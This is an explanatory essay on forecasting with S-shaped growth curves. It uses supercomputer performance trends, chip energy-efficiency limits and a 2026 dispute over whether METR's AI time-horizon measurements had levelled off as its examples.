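The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It uses the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large set of linear equations. Each operator can choose the size of the problem, so Amdahl's limit has little effect on the results. The early totals come from *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) and eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2014), and the latest from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). An exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, here on 64-bit numbers.

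| Period | Combined speed of all 500 (exaFLOP/s) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to November 2013 | 0.00000117 to 0.25 | 1.82-fold | 14 months |
| November 2013 to June 2018 | 0.25 to 1.21 | 1.41-fold | 24 months |
| June 2018 to June 2026 | 1.21 to 18.74 | 1.41-fold | 24 months |

At the old rate, the total would have reached about 600 exaFLOP/s by late 2026, about 30 times the actual figure. But the growth rate was the same from 2018 to 2026 as from 2013 to 2018, whereas on a logistic curve it would have kept falling. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin et al., 2025) also finds a clear break in 2013 and exponential growth at the pace of Moore's law since then. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, put the new rate below Moore's law, probably because he took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months instead of every two years.

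Erich Strohmaier, one of the compilers of the TOP500 list of supercomputers, blames the end of Dennard scaling for the slowdown in the list's performance growth, although that slowdown came years after clock speeds levelled off. The Next Platform reports his explanation of the delay. The slowest machines on the list mostly belong to companies, which bought less when new chips disappointed them. Performance growth for the 500th system fell from 90% a year to 55% in 2008, according to HPCwire (2015). Government laboratories account for most of the list's total performance, and they saved their budgets for an extra year or two to buy larger machines, which hid the slowdown in the total until 2013. Graphics chips probably helped hide it as well, but switching to a more efficient kind of chip gives a gain only once.

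Some observers blamed the recession that began in 2007 instead, but the slower growth outlasted it by many years. Feldman saw no single definitive cause and also pointed to electricity. A computing centre that already uses its full power supply has to build a bigger one or wait for more efficient chips.

A supercomputer's speed is the product of its clock speed, the operations each chip does per clock cycle and the number of chips, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Clock speed had grown about 1.3-fold a year since 1971 and nearly 1.5-fold a year in the 1990s. Dividing the list's earlier yearly growth factor of 1.82 by these rates leaves between 1.2 and 1.4, close to the list's growth rate since 2013. As with Moore's component counts in 1975, one factor stopped growing and the total kept growing more slowly.

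The latest Top500 list, of November 2026, totals 19.57 exaFLOP/s, up 4.4% in six months, and has only 27 new machines, the fewest ever (Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026)). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organizers' view that AI data centres are absorbing the hardware, and most of those data centres do not appear on the list, so the slowdown should not be read as saturation.

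### How much room energy leaves

Since heat stopped the clock, the number of operations a chip can do per joule of energy now matters more than its speed per step. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far it can rise in conventional chips. Their formula for the energy of one 4-bit operation adds the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

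E = QN + cℓNV²

Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of switches per operation, and V is again the voltage. Each switch charges at least one wire, and the wires have capacitance c per metre and average length ℓ.

Q has a physical minimum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and a reliable switch needs at least ten times that. The other values are less certain. Ho and colleagues allow 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and draw values at random from all the ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction.

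This limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, assuming that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. In practice, chips become only about four times as efficient when they switch from 16-bit to 4-bit operations. Measured in 4-bit operations, the limit would be about 840 times the H100's efficiency. Nvidia rates its GB300, one of the leading AI chips in use in 2026, at 15 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second and 1,400 watts, so the limit is about 440 times its efficiency. Germany's Jupiter, the most efficient of the five exascale supercomputers, does 63 billion 64-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation likewise takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 64-bit one, the limit is about 290 times Jupiter's efficiency.

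Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace, a remaining factor of 440 would be used up in about 24 years, around 2050, and a factor of 207 in the early 2040s. One standard deviation moves either date by about six years. Growth would probably slow well before the limit, and may already be slowing. Benhari and colleagues find that the record for supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per joule between 2013 and 2023, but improved little in the lists that followed.

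The limit is optimistic because it counts only wires within the arithmetic unit and leaves out the much larger amount of energy needed to fetch data from memory. It also does not apply to reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy of each switch, or to chips that compute with light or inside the memory itself.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, against a purchase price of $30,000. If chip prices fall far enough, electricity will become the main cost of a calculation. Buyers could get around the clock-speed plateau by using more cores and chips, but those need power. Once efficiency stops improving, total computing power can grow only as fast as its electricity supply.

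## Why early data do not show where a curve will flatten

Neither the slowdown that Moore forecast in 1975 nor the end of rising clock speeds was visible in the growth data beforehand. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this is normal for S-shaped curves. Measurements from before the inflection point determine the growth rate well but contain very little information about the saturation level.

### The damping term

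Sandberg and colleagues write S-shaped growth of any kind as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here H(y) is the damping term. On a logistic curve it is 1 − y/L, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as y rises from 0 to L, but in a real process it need not be linear.

L and the inflection point both depend on H at large values of y. L is the value of y at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where H(y) · y is largest. While y is small, H is close to 1 whatever its later shape, so k is easy to measure. Estimating L from the same data requires measuring how far H has already dropped below 1. When a logistic curve has reached 3% of L, its growth rate is 3% below k, and a forecaster has to detect that shortfall without an independent measurement of k.

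In some cases there is no shortfall to notice. Sandberg and colleagues give the example

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here H stays at 1 until y reaches half of L, and then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is purely exponential up to L/2, which is also the inflection point. The curves for L = 2 and L = 5 coincide until y = 1, and they could not be distinguished even with infinitely many perfect measurements below that point. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would determine its value. In this example, L is not identifiable from data before the inflection point.

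Sandberg and colleagues regard such functions as crude approximations to many real cases. Clock speeds look more like this example than like a logistic curve, since they grew fastest shortly before they stopped growing. Something similar can happen when a population consists of groups that behave differently. In a simulated epidemic with two groups, containing 10% and 90% of the people, two sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days and very different ones afterwards.

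### Small errors on a logistic curve

If the process really is logistic, L is identifiable in principle, because three exact measurements determine the whole curve. With measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃ at equal intervals, and z standing for 1/y, the saturation level follows from

1/L = (z₁z₃ − z₂²) / (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂)

Real measurements contain errors, and before the inflection point small errors in y cause very large errors in L. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at k = 0.7 a year, doubling about once a year. After five years an exponential curve reaches 33.1 and a logistic curve with L = 1,000 reaches 32.1. After ten years they reach 1,097 and 523. The last column of the table adds a logistic curve with L = 100, which starts at 0.94 and has k = 0.765.

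| Years | Exponential | Logistic, L = 1,000 | Logistic, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.17 | 8.11 | 8.61 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 1,097 | 523 | 95 |

For five years the three columns stay within 10% of one another. A forecaster whose measurements are accurate only to 10% could not tell from those years whether growth would level off at 100, at 1,000 or not at all.

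Even early data accurate to 1% can give a badly wrong saturation level. The logistic curve with L = 1,000 passes through 1, 5.727 and 32.085 at years 0, 2.5 and 5, and the formula correctly returns 1,000 from these values. If the middle measurement is 1% too high, the formula returns 534. If it is 1% too low, the formula returns about 10,800, and if it is 2% too low, the result is negative, meaning that no finite saturation level fits. More measurements would average out part of the error, but 1% accuracy is hard to reach with chip data. Even the two published areas of Apple's M1 differ by more than that.

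*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives formulas for calculating how strongly each parameter affects the curve at a given time. When the starting value is small, a 1% increase in L raises y by about y/L per cent, and a 1% increase in k raises it by about kt(1 − y/L) per cent. For the logistic curve with L = 1,000, these approximations give the following figures.

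| Year | Share of L reached | Effect of a 1% higher k | Effect of a 1% higher L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | +3.4% | +0.03% |
| 10 | 52% | +3.3% | +0.5% |
| 15 | 97% | +0.3% | +1.0% |

In year 5 the curve is about 100 times more sensitive to k than to L. By year 15 it is more sensitive to L, and late data determine L well but k poorly. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which reflects how much the probability of the observed data changes when a parameter changes slightly. Where it is small, no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can estimate the parameter precisely. Daly and colleagues, cited by Sandberg and colleagues, calculated this kind of sensitivity for a model of S-shaped growth and found that it shifts from k to L around the inflection point.

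Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, used Fisher information to prove how long a forecaster must wait. They studied two standard models, one for the spread of a disease and one for the spread of a new product. N is the final number of cases or customers, and m is the number observed so far. For any unbiased method, the expected squared relative error in N is at least of the order of

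N² / m³

The error therefore becomes small only when m is well above N to the power of two-thirds. For an epidemic that will eventually infect a million people, that threshold is 10,000 cases. This is only 1% of the final total, but growing from one case to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, compared with about 20 to reach a million. So about two-thirds of the time to prepare has passed before L can be estimated. By contrast, the number of cases needed to estimate the growth rate does not depend on N.

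This bound is optimistic because it assumes that the model is correct and that the only errors come from chance in who catches the disease and when. Baek and colleagues then fitted their model to American records of flu seasons. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, its estimate of the peak's height was off by more than 50% in about half of the seasons, and even at the peak it was off by that much in about 40% of them. When they gave the program the correct N in advance, almost 90% of its early forecasts fell within 50% of the true peak, so most of the difficulty came from estimating N.

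### Turning points that move with the forecaster

Logistic curves fitted to early data also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak went on. The true inflection point came at around step 20. Until then, the fits kept placing it close to the current step, so a forecaster who relied on them would have repeatedly predicted an imminent turning point.

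The fits also tend to put L at about twice the current level. This is the same mistake as placing the inflection point at the present, because a logistic curve has its inflection point at half of L. Sandberg and colleagues point out that twice the current level is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only that L is larger than y. But a fitting program presents this guess as if it were derived from the data. A 2026 dispute over AI time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, is also about whether a fitted turning point is real.

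Market researchers noticed the pattern in the sales of new products much earlier. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, fitted a common sales model to twelve innovations, adding one observation at a time. On average, a 10% rise in the number of buyers so far raised the estimated size of the market by about 5%. The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the model exactly, so a wrong model was not the only cause. Under realistic conditions, the fit could underestimate the market by 20%. But *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) found the opposite bias in estimates of how many homes would install solar panels. Those estimates, too, settled only after installations had peaked.

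Forecasts of the peak in world oil production are the longest-running example. The geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve, as it would if total extraction were logistic, and peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone. In 1956 he forecast a peak in the United States around 1970 and a world peak between 1985 and 2000. American production peaked in 1970 and stayed below that level for more than four decades. World production kept growing after 2000, and forecasters have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak.

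Sandberg and colleagues, who compiled these forecasts, stress that conditions were favourable, because data were plentiful and everyone agreed that the amount of oil in the ground was finite. Not every forecaster fitted an S-curve directly, so the record does not test that method alone. But forecasters could know that a limit existed without knowing its size, because the amount of oil worth extracting depends on prices and drilling methods. Shale drilling lifted American production above its 1970 peak in 2018. Burg and Ausubel's limit on transistor density similarly proved too low.

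COVID-19 forecasts failed much faster. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick expected a final total of 1.76 million cases in the United States. The country had passed that number by the time the paper appeared in July 2020.

### Claims that the level can be estimated early

The physicist Theodore Modis, however, considers such forecasts sound if the forecaster calculates their errors properly. He estimates that he fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves in 22 years. He and Alain Debecker ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure the errors. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports the resulting rule of thumb that the error in L is below 20%, with 90% confidence, when the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

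The rule is consistent with the argument of Sandberg and colleagues, because the curve is half complete at its inflection point. The worked example reaches that point after almost ten years, when the logistic curve is already far below the exponential one. A forecaster also cannot check whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing L. The first five years of the worked example cover 3% of the curve if L is 1,000 and 30% if it is 100. The simulated data were logistic by design, so the error tables do not account for the risk that the real process follows another curve.

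Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, admits that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low. To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later. Modis replies that the miss was within the expected error, which is fair, but errors of that size should be stated with every forecast. The method also depends heavily on judgement. Fitting Microsoft's quarterly revenue gives a very different forecast from fitting its cumulative revenue, and Modis chooses between them by asking whether the company is a passing phenomenon.

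*A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska, 2014) presents a more direct challenge, a method for estimating L from early data. Growth on a logistic curve accelerates most when y reaches 21.1% of L (exactly ½ − √3/6), where the curve's third derivative is zero. The forecaster finds the period in which the yearly additions increased the most and divides the value of y at that time by 0.211. If this worked, it would give L well before the inflection point.

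Rządkowski and colleagues' best example is mobile telephones in Germany. Subscriptions per inhabitant rose from 0.17 in 1998 to 0.28 in 1999 and 0.58 in 2000, so the additions increased most between 1999 and 2000. Dividing the 1999 value by 0.211 gives a saturation level of 1.33 subscriptions per inhabitant, and the actual figure in 2013 was 1.30. But they also describe a second way of calculating the acceleration, which assigns the same jump to the later year and would have given 0.58/0.211, or 2.75. Their method does not specify which version to use, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of about two. For Slovakia, where the maximum was less distinct, their estimates range from 0.57 to 1.89, and the country passed 0.57 in 2003.

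They also applied the method to the loyalty cards of a Polish chain of stores. From ten weeks of data they estimated a final total of about 478,000 cards. By the end of the data, almost two years later, the chain had issued about 464,000 and was adding few new ones. The estimate was close, but it depended on when it was made, because the weekly figures jump up and down and the method uses the first local maximum of the acceleration. Here that maximum was a rise of about 700 cards from one week to the next. One more week of data would have produced a much larger maximum and an estimate of about 615,000, a third too high.

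The 21.1% figure also holds only for a logistic curve. Growth on a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve whose growth rate falls by a constant percentage each year, accelerates most at 7.3% of L. Dividing the level at that point by 0.211 would give about a third of the true L. In the example where H stays at 1 until the halfway point, the same method would give 2.4 times the true L.

### Better forecasts with S-curves

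The most effective remedy is to estimate L from something other than the growth curve. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a disease, which cannot infect more people than there are. Baek and colleagues forecast COVID-19 in American regions by estimating N in places already past their peak and applying it, after adjustments, to similar places where the outbreak had just begun. Their forecasts were much more accurate than an ordinary fit, especially early on. Mosquitoes in Brazil become scarce from May each year, and *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used this to limit the possible dates of the turning point for Zika. Its estimates of the final total improved as the assumed date approached the true one.

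In computing, engineers can sometimes calculate L. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup of a fixed job from a simple timing, and physics gives at least a rough limit on operations per joule. Budgets also limit growth. Epoch AI's estimates imply that spending on AI chips has been growing roughly 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, spending that started at $100 billion a year would pass $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, after 13 years. Buyers would have to slow down long before then, so the calculation gives a latest possible date rather than a forecast.

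An outside estimate of L does not need to be precise to be useful. If y₀ is the starting value, the inflection point of a logistic curve comes at the time

t₀ = ln(L/y₀ − 1) / k

In the worked example, the turning point comes at 9.9 years for a limit of L = 1,000 and at 13.2 years for L = 10,000, so a tenfold error in L moves it by only about three years. The larger danger is overlooking a nearer limit, such as the heat that limited clock speeds.

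Knowing k independently should also help. To test this, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy samples from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with L = 1 and estimated L 500 times. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate k and 1.04 when they used its known value. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they assumed beforehand that L was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so ignoring the data would also give an average estimate of 1.

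Without outside information, a forecaster can at least fit several families of curves and use the disagreement between them to measure how much of a forecast comes from the choice of curve. A Gompertz curve that starts at 0.95, with a growth rate of 0.784 that falls by about 5% a year, stays within about 5% of the logistic curve with L = 1,000 for the first five years, but it levels off at about 6 million. A forecaster cannot choose between the two by quality of fit, and Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam that measures of fit alone are a poor guide to the right model. More flexible curves do not solve the problem. When Van Den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to their model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more as data came in.

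Forecasters with only early data should report a wide range for L, the level at which the curve flattens, instead of a single value. Data from before the inflection point often support only a lower bound on L. In a test on simulated tumours, *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* found that early measurements could show only that the final size would exceed the size already observed. Sandberg and colleagues likewise suggest reading an early estimate of L as a lower bound in most cases. They also mention a rule that forecasts become reliable once the current value, y, exceeds a third of L, but the paper that proposed it had badly underestimated L, so the rule is safe only when L comes from independent evidence.

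Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with a lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. They calculated the whole range of curves compatible with the data instead of one best curve. The curves went from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. They put the probability that the lockdown would produce a peak at 26%, a figure that could be more useful to a planner than a single date for the peak. Spain tightened its measures on 30 March and reached the peak around 18 April. The uncertainty remained even when Castro and colleagues fed the model simulated data without errors.

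### Slowdowns that do not end in a plateau

All of these methods assume the curve will flatten, but growth can also slow and then continue indefinitely. In the model Castro and colleagues used, a lockdown that is too weak bends the curve for a while, and the epidemic then grows exponentially again at a lower rate. At first, the bend looks the same whether or not a peak follows.

Ord (2026) distinguishes three kinds of limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors. A limit on y itself produces a plateau. A limit on how much y can gain per year produces a straight line, as would happen if factories could make only a fixed number of chips a year and nobody threw any away. A limit on the percentage gain per year produces an exponential. Ord thinks the last kind is plausible for AI research because each round of improvement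 takes some minimum time.

The table shows the worked example continued in each of these ways. The straight line begins when the yearly gain reaches 100, and the slower exponential grows at half the original rate after year 5.

| Years | Logistic, L = 1,000 | Gain limited to 100 a year | Growth rate halved after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 523 | 434 | 191 |
| 20 | 999 | 1,434 | 6,311 |

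The curve that looks weakest in year 10 is the highest by far in year 20. By year 10, percentage growth has fallen in all three cases and all three curves bend downwards on a logarithmic scale, so neither sign is evidence of a plateau. The yearly additions are more informative because they shrink after the inflection point of a logistic curve, stay constant on a straight line and keep rising on a slower exponential.

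The TOP500 list has followed the last of these patterns since 2013, but in the first years after the break, its data alone could not have ruled out the start of a plateau.

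## A 2026 forecast that AI progress had passed its midpoint

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to measurements of what AI models can do and concluded that the inflection point had passed eight months earlier. Although these are not measurements of computing power, they allow a real-time test of curve fitting, because new models soon showed whether progress was flattening.

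The measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates it by giving the model many software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. In its original study, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

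### The fitted curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025. According to METR (2026), o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had one of 109 minutes. A logistic curve with its midpoint at around 100 minutes levels off at about 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

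METR had considered a logistic curve and rejected it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that growth had shown no sign of slowing and that early data cannot determine the curve's ceiling.

Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes, so the latest models dominate the fit, just as the latest chips would have dominated Burg and Ausubel's fit if they had used an ordinary scale. The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. A single miss of 71 minutes among the 15 models would produce an average of 340. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so its curve was bound to do worse on a test in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

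Their second model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the horizon, b is the ability of the base model and r is the gain from training models to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this training in September 2024, and r is zero for models without it. Both b and r are logistic functions of the release date t, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit put the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and that of r at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

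Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler case, in which ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all the curves grow, and the growth rate of ability is the sum of theirs. It drops each time a curve levels off, and reaches zero when they all have. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this plateau follows from assuming that no new curve joins the product. Whether progress flattens then depends on whether another breakthrough comparable to reasoning arrives, a question they leave to others. The same question arose with Burg and Ausubel's waves of transistor density.

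They did not claim to have a rigorous forecast. Their stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also claimed in the same paper that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, changed its title from a question to a statement, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeated that the inflection point had passed and added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts.

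### What later models scored

| Model | Date on METR's page | 50% time horizon in hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.9 (1.4 to 6.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | about 16 |

The first two figures come from METR's original set of tasks and the others from a revised set, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scores 5.3 hours. METR had published a score for Opus 4.5 more than six weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data stop one model earlier. That score was well above the implied ceiling of about 200 minutes, although its interval included the ceiling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added 16 days after the date of the paper, lies entirely above the ceiling. The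 fit had wrongly placed the inflection point close to the latest data, an error that Sandberg and colleagues also produced in their simulations.

The split model's forecast also seems to have been too low. At METR's original doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2.9 hours would grow to about 6 hours by June 2026. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then and reasoning was at its midpoint, the ceiling would be about 12 hours, twice that level. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview exceeded it in May.

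METR's own exponential was also too low, since a doubling every seven months implied a horizon of about four hours in February 2026. METR's revised tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a researcher who had expected continued growth and now works at METR, describes software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 that the researcher found "much too conservative" a month later.

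The latest scores are less precise than the earlier ones. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks it had. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. It now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The noise could hide either a speed-up or a slowdown, but the scores are still inconsistent with a ceiling of about three hours.

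*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remains exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models are weaker where success takes judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

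A broader measure also shows no slowdown, at least for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Four curves that fit equally well

The failure of one logistic curve does not prove that growth is exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, treats METR's tasks like exam questions, so an AI model's chance of success depends on its ability and the task's difficulty. Tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis then models how ability changes over time in four ways. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

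| Path of ability over time | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit the existing results about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, or about three when the data include METR's older tests. But their forecasts of when the horizon will reach one month range from late 2027 to almost never. The power law allows growth to speed up or slow down, and the fit favoured speeding up. These data do not rule out the S-curve, but they give no positive evidence of slowing.

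The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. The reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

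Estimates differ most at 80% success. The reanalysis concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. In the comments, a member of METR replied that METR's method already captures some of this effect. For one leading model, the reanalysis gave 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. Another statistician who works with METR got figures about twice as high as METR's.

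The shape of the curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ge and colleagues cite a study by Sinha and colleagues showing that small gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks. If one error spoils a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of finishing 693. Accuracy then levels off towards 100% while task length grows tenfold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no firm basis.

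Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found such an irregularity in METR's scale. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably exaggerated progress between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in early 2025. The irregularity cannot explain the growth since then, because the best models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

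Other critics doubt that the horizon is a good guide to useful work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks are all software development. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks unrealistic and the sample of people small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with data on the companies' own work. There, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolating METR's scale to the latest models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. These are good reasons not to equate the horizon with general ability, but they do not support Ge and colleagues' inflection point, which was a claim about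 METR's measurements.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used the failed forecast as his first example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to forecasters who assume the end comes just as they are writing. He also cites United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off in countries where they kept falling at the same pace, and the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, which repeatedly expected yearly additions of solar power to stop growing when they continued to grow. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that the mistake is common but not how common. Gelsinger's forecast of clock speeds was wrong in the opposite direction.

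Alexander would prefer to forecast from an understanding of the process, as an epidemiologist can from the size of the population. Without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend should be expected to continue for about as long as it already has. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt within the hour, but one that last erupted 100,000 years ago almost certainly will not.

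The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of the trend. If the trend is a years old and will last T years in all, the share already past, a/T, is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least r more years if this share is below a/(a + r), so

P(at least r more years) = a / (a + r)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. He calculates a 7/9 chance that it lasts at least two more years, and so a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is one half.

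Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but this has to mean the median. The mean is infinite, because very long lifetimes are too probable for it to be finite. A distribution of the same family with a mean of seven more years would give P = (a/(a + r))². The trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years, and the median would be only 2.9 years. Alexander admits he does not know what such a distribution would mean for AI.

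The result also depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 (years) | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% |
| Early 2023 | 3.4 | 37% |
| Early 2024 | 2.4 | 45% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

OpenAI in fact released the first GPT model in 2018. Alexander's wording fits a later date than 2019 better, because he says the time until the next change of shape should match the time since the last one. METR's doubling time shortened markedly after 2023, so the last change was probably two or three years old. That change was an acceleration, so a change of shape need not be a slowdown.

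The rule's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People start asking whether a trend will end once it has become conspicuous, and if that tends to happen late in its life, the rule overestimates how long it will last. In 2001, clock speeds had been rising for 30 years, so the rule would have given a 9% chance that growth would stop within three years. It stopped in 2004. One unlikely event doesn't refute the rule, which is meant only for forecasters who lack information such as Intel's projections of chip power. Alexander says that anyone who has a model of AI progress should use that model instead.

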